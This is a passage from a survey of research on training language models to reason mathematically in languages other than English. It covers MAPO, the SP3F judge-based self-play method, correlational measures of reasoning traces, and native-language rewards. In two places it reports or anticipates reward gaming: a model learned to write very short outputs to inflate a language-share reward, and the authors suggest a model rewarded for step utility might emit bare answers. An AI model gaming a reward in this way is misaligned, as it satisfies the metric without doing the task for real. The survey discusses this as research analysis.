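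#### Closeness compared with correctness

She and colleagues did not try the most obvious alternative, using DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues later did, with 30 sampled solutions per question. They also tested a version that needs no answer key. It treats solutions in other languages as preferred if they reach the most common final answer among the English samples. The table gives average accuracy on MGSM in ten languages.

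| How pairs were chosen | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| At random | 58.7% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| Translation probability (MAPO) | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| Agreement with the most common English answer | 65.1% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| Agreement with the known correct answer | 65.8% | 61.4% | 61.6% |

MAPO did better than random pairs for all three models, even though its pairs were hardly more likely to favour a correct solution. Closeness to the English steps therefore seems to help in itself. Preferring correct answers worked better still, by 5.6 points for one model and about 1.4 for the others. Each model was trained for only one round, so the comparison may understate what MAPO achieves over three rounds.

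The choice of English solution also mattered. For Llama-3.2-3B, a randomly chosen English solution was correct 81.0% of the time, while one with the most common answer was correct 90.8% of the time. Using random English solutions instead lowered MGSM accuracy from 65.1% to 62.0%. A poor measure of closeness lowered accuracy even with the more reliable English solutions. Ranking solutions by their embedding similarity to these reduced accuracy to 57.8%, a point below the untrained model.

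Zhang, Liang and colleagues also retested LIDR, a method that always ranks a translation of the model's English answer above the answer the model wrote directly in the other language. LIDR reduced average MGSM accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points for all three models. They attribute this to translation errors and unnatural wording in the translated answers.

#### Does the reference have to be English?

The published paper by She and colleagues tests Spanish reference traces. After one round, MetaMathOctopus-7B, another model in the study, rose from 53.0% on MSVAMP to 61.1% with English references and 59.9% with Spanish ones. On MGSM it rose from 45.5% to 48.9% and 47.7%, respectively. Spanish references therefore produced most of the gain seen with English ones.

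This doesn't show that English ways of reasoning are unimportant. The model had learned to solve problems in Spanish from translated English solutions, so its Spanish reference traces probably followed English methods, like the translated Swahili references that Lundin and colleagues used. To test the method of reasoning as well, the researchers would have needed reference traces that people originally wrote in Spanish.

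She and colleagues argue that alignment with English is what improves reasoning in the other languages. Part of their evidence is the answer consistency ratio:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|E \cap L|}{|L|}$$

Here $L$ is the set of questions that the model gets right in another language, and $E$ is the set it gets right in English, so the ratio is the share of $L$ that is also in $E$. The ratio rose in every language, but it also rises when a model gets better at English. If correct answers in the two languages were unrelated, the ratio would equal the model's English accuracy. For MathOctopus-7B on MSVAMP, that accuracy rose from 46.4% to 58.4%, so the ratio would have risen by 12 points without any alignment.

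The timing is also evidence against a simple link between agreement with English and accuracy. In DPO training, accuracy jumped within the first 100 steps and then stayed fairly level, while the answer consistency ratio kept rising.

### SP3F

SP3F stands for Self-Play with Privileged Pairwise Feedback. "Self-play" means that a model's outputs compete with each other. The feedback is "privileged" because the judge receives an English reference trace that the model in training does not. *Gained in Translation* applies the method in 18 languages to Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model without the company's usual instruction training.

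In the first stage, the researchers had GPT-5-Nano translate competition problems and their English solutions into all 18 languages, then fine-tuned the model on the translations. This makes the model answer correctly more often, so the next stage has correct answers to reward. The paper describes SP3F as needing no data in the target languages, meaning no text originally written in them.

The second stage uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For each question, the model writes $N = 8$ outputs, and output $i$ earns

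$$R_i = a_i + f_i + \ell_i + w_i$$

The first three terms are each 0 or 1 and reward a correct answer ($a_i$), the required format ($f_i$) and having more than 70% of the output in the user's language ($\ell_i$). The researchers first tried a language reward that rose with the share of text in that language, but the model learned to write very short outputs to raise that share.

The last term is the output's win rate against the other outputs in its group:

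$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}$$

To find $p_{ij}$, GPT-4o-mini reads outputs $i$ and $j$ alongside the question and the English solution, then picks the output closer in meaning to that solution. It does this twice, with the outputs in opposite orders, because AI judges often favour a particular position. $p_{ij}$ is 1 if output $i$ wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once, and 0 if it loses both times. An output that beats five of the other seven and ties with one has a win rate of 5.5/7, or 0.79.

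Each question therefore requires 56 judgements, compared with eight if the judge scored every output once. With 32 questions per step and 500 steps, training takes about 900,000 judgements.

The win rates in a group always average one half, and they still distinguish between attempts when all eight answers are wrong. But the judge can't make a wrong answer outscore a correct one in the same language and format. At most, a wrong answer that wins every comparison ties with a correct answer that loses every comparison, since each earns a total of 1 from the answer and judge terms. PB-RLSVR's sum of similarity scores doesn't guarantee this.

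The guarantee doesn't cover the language reward. A correct solution in English and a wrong one in Swahili each earn 2 points if both are properly formatted, so the win rate determines which scores higher. A judge comparing how close each is to an English text might well choose the English solution.

#### Cyclic preferences

An AI judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the tray example, traces A and B have the same steps, so the judge might choose A because its wording matches the English reference. It might choose B over C because B has the same steps as the reference. But A and C differ in both language and method, and this time the judge might give more weight to the user's language and choose C.

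No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. A Bradley–Terry reward model must therefore misrepresent at least one of the comparisons. If the judge is equally consistent on all three comparisons, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of either option winning each comparison, although the judge has a clear preference every time.

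Win rates can be computed even when the judge's preferences don't form a consistent order. If the judge prefers trace A to B, B to C, and C to A, each trace wins one of its two comparisons and gets 0.5, so none gains an advantage. If a wrong trace D joins the group and loses to all three, its win rate is 0 and the others remain tied at 0.67.

The cancellation is exact only when A, B and C are equally common. In a group with one A, two Bs and one C, trace A has a win rate of 0.67, each B has 0.5 and C has 0.33. Training would make A more common, and once there were two As, C would have the highest win rate. The model could in principle keep shifting from one kind of solution to another. The researchers cite an earlier proof that this kind of self-play is robust to cyclic preferences, but they also try to reduce the number of cycles. They found that cycles became more likely as the number of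 outputs grew, and that a judge with the English solution consistently had fewer cycles than a judge without it.

#### Where the gains came from

The researchers tested the model after each stage on four benchmarks. MGSM and MT Math100, a translated set of harder problems, test mathematics. Belebele tests reading comprehension, and Global MMLU Lite tests general knowledge.

| Training | Average | MGSM | MT Math100 | Belebele | Global MMLU Lite |
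|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.79% | 22.15% | 21.16% | 7.52% | 8.34% |
| Translated solutions | 21.70% | 33.66% | 26.72% | 12.94% | 13.48% |
| Translated solutions, then checkable rewards | 57.79% | 65.34% | 44.50% | 68.18% | 53.15% |
| SP3F (the same, with the judge) | 61.91% | 72.50% | 56.84% | 67.54% | 50.76% |

The translated solutions contributed 7 points of the total 47-point gain, the checkable rewards 36 and the judge 4. Much of the early improvement probably came from better formatting. Belebele offers four answers per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the untrained model's score of 7.52% suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format.

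The judge helped mainly in mathematics. With it, scores rose by 7.2 points on MGSM and 12.3 on MT Math100, but fell by 0.6 points on Belebele and 2.4 on Global MMLU Lite. In Arabic, accuracy on Global MMLU Lite dropped from 52.0% to 42.9%. All the training problems were mathematical. The researchers suggest that stronger limits on how far the model can change might reduce such losses.

Some of the gain on MT Math100 may have come from using less of the user's language. Average language consistency on that test was 86.1% with checkable rewards alone and 82.9% with the judge, but some languages fell much further:

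| Language, MT Math100 | Accuracy without judge | Accuracy with judge | Language consistency without judge | Language consistency with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 12.6% | 35.9% | 97.2% | 68.2% |
| Swahili | 11.9% | 27.1% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| Thai | 37.9% | 56.3% | 46.1% | 34.7% |

The paper doesn't report joint accuracy, but from these figures, it must have been between 9.8% and 12.6% in Telugu without the judge and between 4.1% and 35.9% with it. The gains on MGSM are easier to interpret. Accuracy in Telugu rose from 14.3% to 34.1% while every output stayed in Telugu, and accuracy in Swahili rose from 12.2% to 20.5% with 99.7% language consistency.

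SP3F also did better overall than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the model, which averaged 55.87%. SP3F used 125,000 training examples, while Alibaba had used about a million. But on MT Math100, which has harder problems, the Instruct model scored 60.08% when it first translated each question into English, more than SP3F's 56.84%, although only 59% of its outputs were in the user's language.

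#### How much the English solution helps

A judge might improve training even without an English solution, so the researchers also trained a model with a judge that didn't see one. That model averaged 63.5%. The model whose judge saw the English solution averaged 64.6%, scoring 3.2 points higher on MT Math100 and 1.1 higher on MGSM, but 1.0 lower on Global MMLU Lite.

These averages don't match the 61.91% reported for SP3F in the main results, so subtracting one set from the other would be unsafe. MT Math100 is an exception because both comparisons give 56.8% for the full method. Checkable rewards alone reached 44.5% there, and adding a judge without the reference raised this to 53.6%. If the conditions were the same, about three-quarters of the judge's contribution did not depend on access to an English solution.

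The instructions for the judge without the reference also mistakenly said that the correct solution would be provided. This may have confused the judge and made the reference look more useful than it is.

The researchers recombined reasoning and final answers from different outputs to see how the reference affects individual judgements. They counted reasoning as right if it had originally led to the correct answer. The table shows how often the judge chose the output with the right reasoning.

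| Comparison | With English solution | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning and answer against wrong reasoning and answer | 85.77% | 76.42% |
| Right against wrong reasoning, both with the right answer | 77.16% | 81.08% |
| Right against wrong reasoning, both with a wrong answer | 59.90% | 46.53% |

The English steps may have contributed little to the increase from 76% to 86%, because the reference also contains the correct final answer. A judge given only that answer might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

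When both answers are wrong, the judge can't choose between them by the final answer and has to compare the reasoning. In these cases, the English solution raised the judge's accuracy from slightly below chance to about 60%. This supports the paper's argument that SP3F helps when a model still fails most problems, as often happens in low-resource languages. But 60% is only ten points above chance, so the judge's feedback is least reliable when the model has little else to learn from.

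When both answers were right, the English solution made the judge less accurate. The matching final answer may have led the judge to overlook faults in the reasoning. Some of the right reasoning may also have used a different method from the English solution, while the wrong reasoning stayed closer to it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Valid solutions that differ from the English one

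The judge's instructions tell it to choose the output closest in meaning and intent to the English solution. They don't mention other valid methods, so trace B should beat trace C even though both are correct.

Suppose a group contains traces B, C and D and a nonsensical trace, E, and the judge ranks them B, D, C, E. All four are in Swahili and properly formatted, so they all earn the language and format rewards, which the table leaves out.

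| Trace | Answer reward | Win rate | Total | Advantage | Advantage without judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (English steps) | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| C (profit per tray) | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| D (English steps, wrong result) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| E (no sense) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

Training still makes C more likely, but less so than it would without the judge. MAPO gives C no reward for its correct answer, so the same ranking would train the model to prefer D.

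As with M-Thinker, training discourages C once the model is good at a problem. If C beats every wrong answer and loses to every other correct one, it scores below the group's average when seven or eight of the eight answers are correct. This happens even if C is almost as close to the English solution as the other correct answers, because a win rate depends only on how the answers rank.

The tests of judge accuracy don't measure this effect, since every comparison included one trace that the researchers counted as wrong. To measure it directly, researchers could give the judge two correct solutions that use different methods and check how often it chooses the one that matches the reference.

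*Gained in Translation* offers some evidence that its models haven't just learned to imitate the reference. When the judge without the English solution compared outputs from the trained models, it preferred those from models trained with the English solution to those from models trained on its own feedback. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are better in general, not just better at scoring well with one judge. However, both judges are GPT-4o-mini and may share a preference for English-style solutions. The preferred models also solved more of the mathematics problems, which could explain the result without any difference in style. Human judges who read the languages would provide a more independent test.

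If a model's different methods fail on different problems, losing some of them could reduce its accuracy. In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning traces in different languages often provide complementary signals for solving mathematics problems. They sampled solutions in several languages and used a reward model to choose among them. With few samples, this improved results even for English, the strongest single language. In the first version of their paper, She and colleagues had called the dominant language the "upper bound" for reasoning in other languages, but in the published version they call it only "a better reference".

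## Does resemblance to English reasoning predict correct answers in other languages?

Ki and colleagues found that, on average across nine languages, a model's reasoning trace in mathematics was more likely to be correct if it resembled the same model's English trace. But when they used similarity to English to choose one trace out of 32, it helped only modestly on hard problems, and a measure that doesn't involve English worked better. Neither result shows what would happen if developers rewarded these measures during training.

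The study covers four open models. Two are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion. The models answered the translated AIME problems and MGSM-Rev2, a revision of MGSM that changes 15.8% of the questions on average to fix translation errors and ambiguities. The languages were English, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

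Some of the traces differed in the same way as traces B and C. One question is about the weekly income of a farmer whose chickens lay 252 eggs a day, which he sells for $2 a dozen. In English, the 7-billion-parameter model's plan was to count the week's eggs, divide by 12 and multiply by the price. In Bengali, it used an equally sound method, finding the price of one egg, then the income for a day ($42) and for a week ($294).

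### Sixteen measures of a trace

Two of the study's 16 measures compare a trace with the English trace for the same question. Semantic similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. Structural similarity compares the order of the steps, regardless of wording. GPT-4o first labels each step by its function, such as planning, calculating or checking. An algorithm then finds the best-matching stretches of the two sequences of labels, adding 2 points for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch or gap. Dividing the total by the highest possible score gives a number between 0 and 1.

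Direct utility needs no English trace. GPT-4o notes which earlier steps each step relies on, and the researchers follow these links back from the final answer:

$$\text{direct utility} = \frac{\text{number of steps that lead to the final answer}}{\text{number of steps in the trace}}$$

The final step counts as one of the steps that lead to the answer. Here are the three measures for the Swahili tray solutions, with invented values for semantic similarity:

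| Measure | Trace B (English steps) | Trace C (profit per tray) | Trace D (English steps, wrong result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity to trace A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Structural similarity to trace A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct utility | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Trace B has two calculations before the answer, and trace C has one. C's shorter sequence exactly matches the end of the English one, so structural similarity does not distinguish the two methods. Only semantic similarity is higher for B, and none of the three measures reveals the mistake in D. If trace C also included an unused calculation of the cost of five trays, its direct utility would fall to 0.67.

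The other 13 measures are:

- translation quality, an automatic estimate of how well the question was translated;
- the number of steps;
- validity, which uses a language-inference model to judge whether each step follows from the steps it relies on;
- indirect utility, the share of steps that support a step already counted in direct utility;
- V-information, the amount by which reading the trace raises the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer;
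- eight shares, one for each function a step can have, including self-checking, uncertainty management (expressing confusion or trying another approach) and result consolidation (bringing intermediate results together).

Direct and indirect utility are almost the same measure. Any step that supports a useful step also leads to the final answer, so indirect utility leaves out little more than the final step.

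### How similarity relates to accuracy

For each model, language and measure, Ki and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer from the value of the measure:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z), \qquad z = \frac{x - \mu}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the measure's value for a trace, $\mu$ and $s$ are its mean and standard deviation in that language, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The fitted number $\beta$ is positive if higher values go with correct answers. The researchers report the change in predicted accuracy from one standard deviation below the mean to one above:

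$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \sigma(\alpha + \beta) - \sigma(\alpha - \beta)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, predicted accuracy rises from 38% to 62%, a change of 24 percentage points.

Both kinds of similarity to English were associated with higher accuracy. On AIME, structural similarity had a larger effect than semantic similarity for all four models. Better translations of the question, higher direct utility, and larger shares of calculation and result consolidation also predicted correct answers. Uncertainty management generally predicted wrong answers, and the number of steps made almost no difference. In a regression that included all the measures, semantic similarity and utility stayed strongly positive, though with smaller effects, so similarity helps predict accuracy even after accounting for utility.

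None of the measures predicted accuracy well in English on MGSM-Rev2. Ki and colleagues suggest that models can often solve these easy English problems internally and use the trace mainly to present the answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models rely more on the written trace in other languages than in English, although less so as they get larger.

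However, $\Delta\text{Acc}$ may be smaller in English partly because English accuracy is close to the maximum. If a model is right about 95% of the time, the same $\beta$ of 0.5 changes predicted accuracy by only 5 points, from 92% to 97%.

### Other reasons for the association

Question difficulty alone could produce the association. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard question. All the Swahili traces for the easy question have a similarity of 0.9 to the English trace, and 90% of them are correct. All the traces for the hard question have a similarity of 0.6, and 10% are correct. The mean similarity is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the regression gives a $\Delta\text{Acc}$ of 80 points, even though similarity can't distinguish correct traces from wrong ones on either question.

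This matters for training because GRPO compares only traces for the same question. A regression can remove the effect of question difficulty by including a separate term for each question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) did this in a study of reasoning puzzles and also controlled for length. With those controls, the density of self-corrections was not significantly related to correctness in either puzzle set. The regressions by Ki and colleagues have no per-question terms, so some of their effects could also shrink if those terms were added.

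Mistranslated questions could have a similar effect. If a translation changes the problem, the model's trace will differ from the English one and its answer will probably be wrong. GPT-4o-mini translated the AIME questions, and their estimated translation quality was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for MGSM-Rev2. But bad translations can't explain all of models' difficulty outside English. When *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) gave models English questions and had them reason in other languages, accuracy still fell, most of all in Swahili and Telugu.

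Correct traces also resemble each other because they contain the same numbers. Every correct solution to the tray problem contains 600, and many also contain 4,200 and 3,600. A correct Swahili trace would probably resemble a correct Chinese trace for the same reason. Ki and colleagues measured similarity only to English, so their findings can't show whether English is a better guide than another language.

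#### Were the English traces correct?

The English traces were not all correct. The paper's description of the similarity measures doesn't mention checking the English answers, and in one of its examples Qwen3-8B answered correctly in Chinese but not in English. The question asks how many half-hour episodes someone watched on Wednesday, given that they watched seven hours of television that week. In Chinese, the model added up all five days and answered 3. In English, it left out Thursday and Friday and answered 10.

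A trace that resembles a wrong English trace should be less likely to reach a correct answer, so the study may understate how well similarity to correct English traces predicts correct answers. But English traces are also more likely to be wrong on hard questions, where traces in other languages may be both wrong and dissimilar to the English ones, which would strengthen the association between similarity and correctness. The published results don't separate these opposing effects.

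The unfiltered comparison is closest to MAPO, which also doesn't check whether its English solutions are correct. M-Thinker uses only correct English solutions, so weak results for similarity in this study count less against M-Thinker's reward.

#### How much English was in the other traces?

A trace partly in English will resemble the English trace, and it may also be more accurate because the model reasons better in English. Ki and colleagues used a language detector to ensure that every trace was in the question's language. But Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B almost never reason in some of these languages. On 70 competition problems in Spanish, French and Arabic, at most 0.1% of their traces were in the question's language, even though the models were instructed to use it.

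Different prompts may explain the difference. Still, one trace listed as French, which the paper shows in English translation, includes a remark that "10% de cette somme" translates to 10% of this amount. A model reasoning in French would have little reason to translate the phrase. If many traces contain English passages, the association between similarity and accuracy could partly reflect the advantage of reasoning in English.

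### Measures that reverse between languages

Some measures correlate with higher accuracy in one language and lower accuracy in another. On MGSM-Rev2, more self-checking correlated with more correct answers in English but fewer in Swahili and Telugu. These reversals were more common on AIME, where explicitly stating the final answer correlated with higher accuracy in English but sometimes with lower accuracy in other languages.

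An example in the paper suggests why the link between self-checking and correct answers reverses in Swahili. In English, the model checked a step, reached a conclusion and moved on. In Swahili, its checks contradicted each other, and it kept reopening points it had already settled. GPT-4o gave both kinds of step the same label. The reversal may therefore mean that the model checks its work badly in Swahili, not that checking is a bad way to reason in that language. A reward that discouraged all self-checking in Swahili would also discourage useful checks.

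*AhaPro* (2026) examined reconsiderations in reasoning traces for rebus puzzles, which represent words or phrases as pictures and symbols. English traces contained more apparent reconsiderations, but only 21.1% of them substantially changed the reasoning, compared with 47.5% in Chinese. The puzzles differed between the languages, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, they show that counting reconsiderations without checking whether they change the reasoning can be misleading.

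The evidence for reversals in individual languages is weak. Covering every model, language, measure and benchmark takes about 1,250 regressions, and roughly 60 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The study tests whether effects differ significantly between English and all the other languages together, but that test doesn't establish a reversal in Swahili or Telugu alone. On AIME, the regressions for each language use only 60 questions, and an accuracy of 50% on that many questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points.

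The validity results are also doubtful, because the scores were tiny. Bengali AIME traces from the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The language-inference model is probably poor at detecting when one line of algebra follows from another. Validity's effect on AIME was close to one in English, meaning that predicted accuracy rose from almost 0% to almost 100%, but it was negative in some other languages. These reversals may come from how validity was measured.

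The step labels have barely been checked outside English. Native speakers of French, Russian and Chinese reviewed two MGSM-Rev2 traces per language, and their majority verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's labels and links in 87.5% to 100% of cases. Nobody reviewed traces in Swahili or Telugu, where the association between self-checking and correct answers reversed. Readers can easily miss unusual reasoning in such languages. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes reasoned in Russian about questions in Kazakh, which its researchers noticed only because one of them was fluent in both.

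### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

Ki and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for patterns they hadn't thought to measure. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent each text with a few active features out of a large set, which makes the features easier to interpret individually. They split the traces into chunks of up to 400 words, computed an embedding for each chunk, and trained a separate autoencoder on the embeddings for each model and language. They kept the 20 features most strongly correlated with correct or incorrect answers. GPT-4o then compared ten chunks that strongly activated a feature with ten that didn't, and described the difference.

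| Language and test | Concept | Accuracy difference when present | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, MGSM-Rev2 | Questions and reconsiders its reading of the problem | +24 points | 92% |
| German, MGSM-Rev2 | Repeats the same phrase or step word for word | −82 points | 13% |
| Spanish, AIME | Often writes "Wait" before reconsidering a step | −17 points | 83% |
| Chinese, AIME | Uses deductions and checks to verify earlier calculations | +38 points | 62% |

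These results broadly agree with the regressions, since reconsidering was associated with correct answers in English and wrong ones in Spanish. In Chinese, as in English, checking earlier work was associated with higher accuracy, so the divide isn't simply between English and all other languages.

The German concept may describe a technical failure rather than a way of reasoning. A model that repeats a phrase word for word can get stuck in a loop and never reach an answer. Li, Li and colleagues found such loops in every non-English language they used to fine-tune Qwen3-4B. After fine-tuning, 21.1% of the model's non-English traces failed to finish, up from 4.7%.

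There is also reason to be cautious about the size of the differences. The researchers chose the features for their correlation with accuracy, which tends to make the effects look larger than they are. The +24-point difference in English comes from comparing 92% of the examples with the remaining 8%.

The concepts varied by language. For the two distilled models on MGSM-Rev2, the researchers compared the descriptions of the ten leading concepts in each pair of languages. Average similarity was 0.65 between Spanish and French, 0.57 between English and German, and 0.22 between English and Swahili. It was only 0.18 between English and Chinese, although the models had plenty of training text in both.

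### Choosing one trace out of 32

The selection test controls for question difficulty because it compares traces for the same question. Ki and colleagues had each model write 32 traces per question and chose the one with the highest value on a single measure. They then compared the accuracy of these choices with that of random choices. The table shows the AIME results, averaged over the nine languages other than English.

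| How the trace was chosen | Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.3% | 24.4% | 39.7% | 45.8% |
| Semantic similarity to English | 20.0% | 29.7% | 42.2% | 46.9% |
| Structural similarity to English | 20.4% | 29.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Direct utility | 24.6% | 35.1% | 48.9% | 51.2% |
| Indirect utility | 22.8% | 34.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% |
| Result consolidation | 22.1% | 31.1% | 52.3% | 50.4% |

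Direct utility improved accuracy over random choice by 5.4 to 10.7 percentage points, which the paper reports as "up to 10%". The largest relative gain was 44%, for the distilled 7B model. Direct utility, indirect utility and result consolidation were significantly better than random choice for all four models. Semantic similarity improved accuracy by 1.1 to 5.3 points and structural similarity by 1.9 to 8.3, but the researchers describe these gains as not statistically significant.

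A gain that isn't statistically significant could still be real. For Qwen3-4B, structural similarity came within one point of direct utility, so this comparison doesn't show that utility is the better guide for every model.

On the easier MGSM-Rev2, semantic similarity raised the weakest model's accuracy from 36.9% to 43.0%, and direct utility raised it to 40.2%. Neither measure raised the accuracy of the other three models by more than three points. These results fit the argument that English guidance helps most where a model is weak, although the same model gained only 1.7 points from such guidance on AIME, where it was even weaker.

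The gains also depend on the number of traces. M-Thinker and SP3F train on groups of eight, so the results for eight traces are closer to the choices made during their training. With eight AIME traces per question, the gains were 3.5 to 8.4 points for direct utility and 0.1 to 1.6 points for semantic similarity.

#### A fair comparison?

The test may underestimate how well similarity to English predicts correct answers. The embedding model was designed for sentences, while AIME traces average 275 steps, and a single embedding can hardly capture an argument that long. M-Thinker's judge compares intermediate results instead, which might better distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) found that overall similarity can stay high even when the steps and their order differ. This happened in all 21 language pairs tested and between two English traces.

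Unlike semantic similarity, direct utility also benefits from having GPT-4o read the whole trace to decide which steps support the answer. GPT-4o may notice when the argument fails, so some of the gain could come from its own mathematical ability. Asking it simply to choose the best trace would have tested this. GPT-4o also had instructions to make sure that a path led from earlier sentences to the final answer, which could make weak arguments look better connected than they are.

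The gain may also come from excluding unfinished traces. A trace that runs out of room to finish has no final answer from which to follow the links back. If the researchers gave such traces a utility of zero, choosing by utility would filter them out, and any method that skipped unfinished traces would get the same benefit.

Ki and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same questions for the regressions and the selection test. They also chose which measures to test partly by how strongly they related to accuracy in the regressions. The 32 traces were new samples, but a measure that happened to work on these 60 AIME questions would look useful in both analyses. The nine languages are not nine independent tests either, since they all use translations of the same questions.

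Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. Choosing the most common answer takes almost no extra compute, and it clearly beat a single solution in the MATH500 experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues. Rajaee and colleagues gained up to 10 points on MGSM by letting a reward model choose among traces in several languages rather than just one language. That is more than any single measure gained on MGSM-Rev2, although the models differed.

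### From correlation to reward design

Ki and colleagues conclude that rewards should not rely on similarity to English alone. They suggest adapting the reward to each language and adding other signals, such as direct utility. Their results justify testing such rewards, but a measure that predicts correct answers doesn't necessarily make a useful reward.

The regressions compare correct traces with wrong ones, so they are mainly relevant to training without an answer key, which many of PB-RLSVR's questions lack. When developers have an answer key, they already know which traces are correct, so a measure that only predicts correctness adds no information.

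To justify a similarity reward when every attempt is wrong, researchers would need to show that the more English-like of two wrong traces contains better reasoning. SP3F's judge, which was given the English solution, did only somewhat better than chance when both traces were wrong. When several attempts are correct, researchers would need to train a model and test whether favouring the more English-like ones improves its answers to new questions.

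Training a model to score well on a measure can also make that measure stop predicting correct answers. A trace with only the final answer has the maximum direct utility of 1, because the final step counts and there are no others. Such traces may be rare among ordinary samples, but a model rewarded for direct utility could learn to write them. It could also stop checking its work, since a check that changes nothing usually doesn't lead to the answer.

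Giving the reward only for correct answers would remove some of these incentives. Li, Li and colleagues found that when they added a language bonus to the correctness reward, wrong answers received it too, so they limited the bonus to correct answers. A utility bonus would need the same limit, because trace D has perfect utility but the wrong answer. Even then, a correct guess with no reasoning would receive the full bonus.

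A reward can also have a purpose other than predicting correct answers. The overlap score that Lundin and colleagues used to encourage good Swahili made the text more recognisably Swahili during training, according to a language detector. They note that the score measures only wording, not whether each step is valid, so a weak correlation with accuracy would not be a flaw.

### Training evidence

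Ki and colleagues leave causal tests to later work, and there appears to be no published reply to their argument. No published study appears to have trained a model on their measures. The closest is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which used a score for trace structure to help select Greek training examples, but not as a reward during reinforcement learning. It also discarded every trace with a wrong final answer.

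Experiments with translated training data give some support for English-derived reasoning. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* found that fine-tuning on traces translated from English worked better than fine-tuning on traces a larger model wrote directly in the target language. Anugraha and colleagues found the reverse for AI judges.

*Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) reports that training on translated reasoning traces barely improved the model. The developers had translated 30% of their English traces into Korean, and thirty Korean annotators had reviewed samples for naturalness and accuracy. The developers suspect that translation made the reasoning less natural. They switched to training the model to reason in English and answer in Korean.

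None of these experiments isolates resemblance to English, because translated and directly written traces can also differ in accuracy, detail and fluency. A cleaner test would train copies of one model on the same Swahili questions and reward all of them for correct answers. One copy would get no other reward, while each of the others would get a bonus for direct utility, for similarity to a correct English trace, or for similarity to a correct Chinese trace. If the English and Chinese bonuses worked equally well, the benefit would come from having a correct solution to follow, whatever its language.

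## What is gained and lost by rewarding reasoning in the user's own language?

Rewarding a model for reasoning in the user's language gives users a reasoning trace in their own language, but usually lowers accuracy. In the largest comparison so far, by Dobler and colleagues, accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Other experiments have found losses of about ten points, and one model lost 40.8. The size of the loss depends largely on how long and hard the problems are, and on how much training the model has had in reasoning in that language.

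### One recipe in eleven languages

Dobler and colleagues trained nine open models with the same method, varying the language of the training questions and the language that the reward favoured. The models have 1 to 8 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. Three are base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained each model in separate runs for English and the ten other languages of MGSM, and in one run that mixed all 11.

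The training questions came from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles in logic, arithmetic, algebra and similar subjects and checks the answers. Each kind of puzzle started at its easiest level and became harder once the model got more than 70% of its last 32 attempts right.

Under the native-language reward, a correct and well-formatted trace earned 2 if it was in Swahili (1 for the answer and 0.5 each for format and language) and 1.5 if it was in English. A wrong answer earned nothing. Training therefore favoured Swahili as long as the model was more than three-quarters as accurate in Swahili as in English. Starting with easy puzzles probably helped keep the two accuracies close. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the language bonus never grew out of proportion to the reward for a correct answer.

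Models received the native-language reward only in languages they already used in at least 2.5% of their traces. The base models and the two Gemma models qualified in all ten languages. SmolLM3 and two of the three Qwen3 models with later training qualified only in Chinese, while the third, Qwen3-8B, qualified in Chinese, German and Russian. The average leads for English come from the five models that qualified in every language. They are weak evidence about models that have already learned to reason almost entirely in English, which might lose more from a change of language.

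On questions in the training language, models with the native-language reward reasoned in that language 94.9% of the time, and models with the English-reasoning reward used English 90.7% of the time. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher on average with the English-reasoning reward, and the gap was clearly larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German. It was especially wide for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. After training on Swahili questions, the model's accuracy on new kinds of tasks in Swahili rose by 7.6 points if it reasoned in English and by 0.3 points if it reasoned in Swahili.

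The 2.8-point average lead excludes eight pairs of runs in which one of the models did not reason in the language it was rewarded for using. Including them reduces the lead to 2.4 points.

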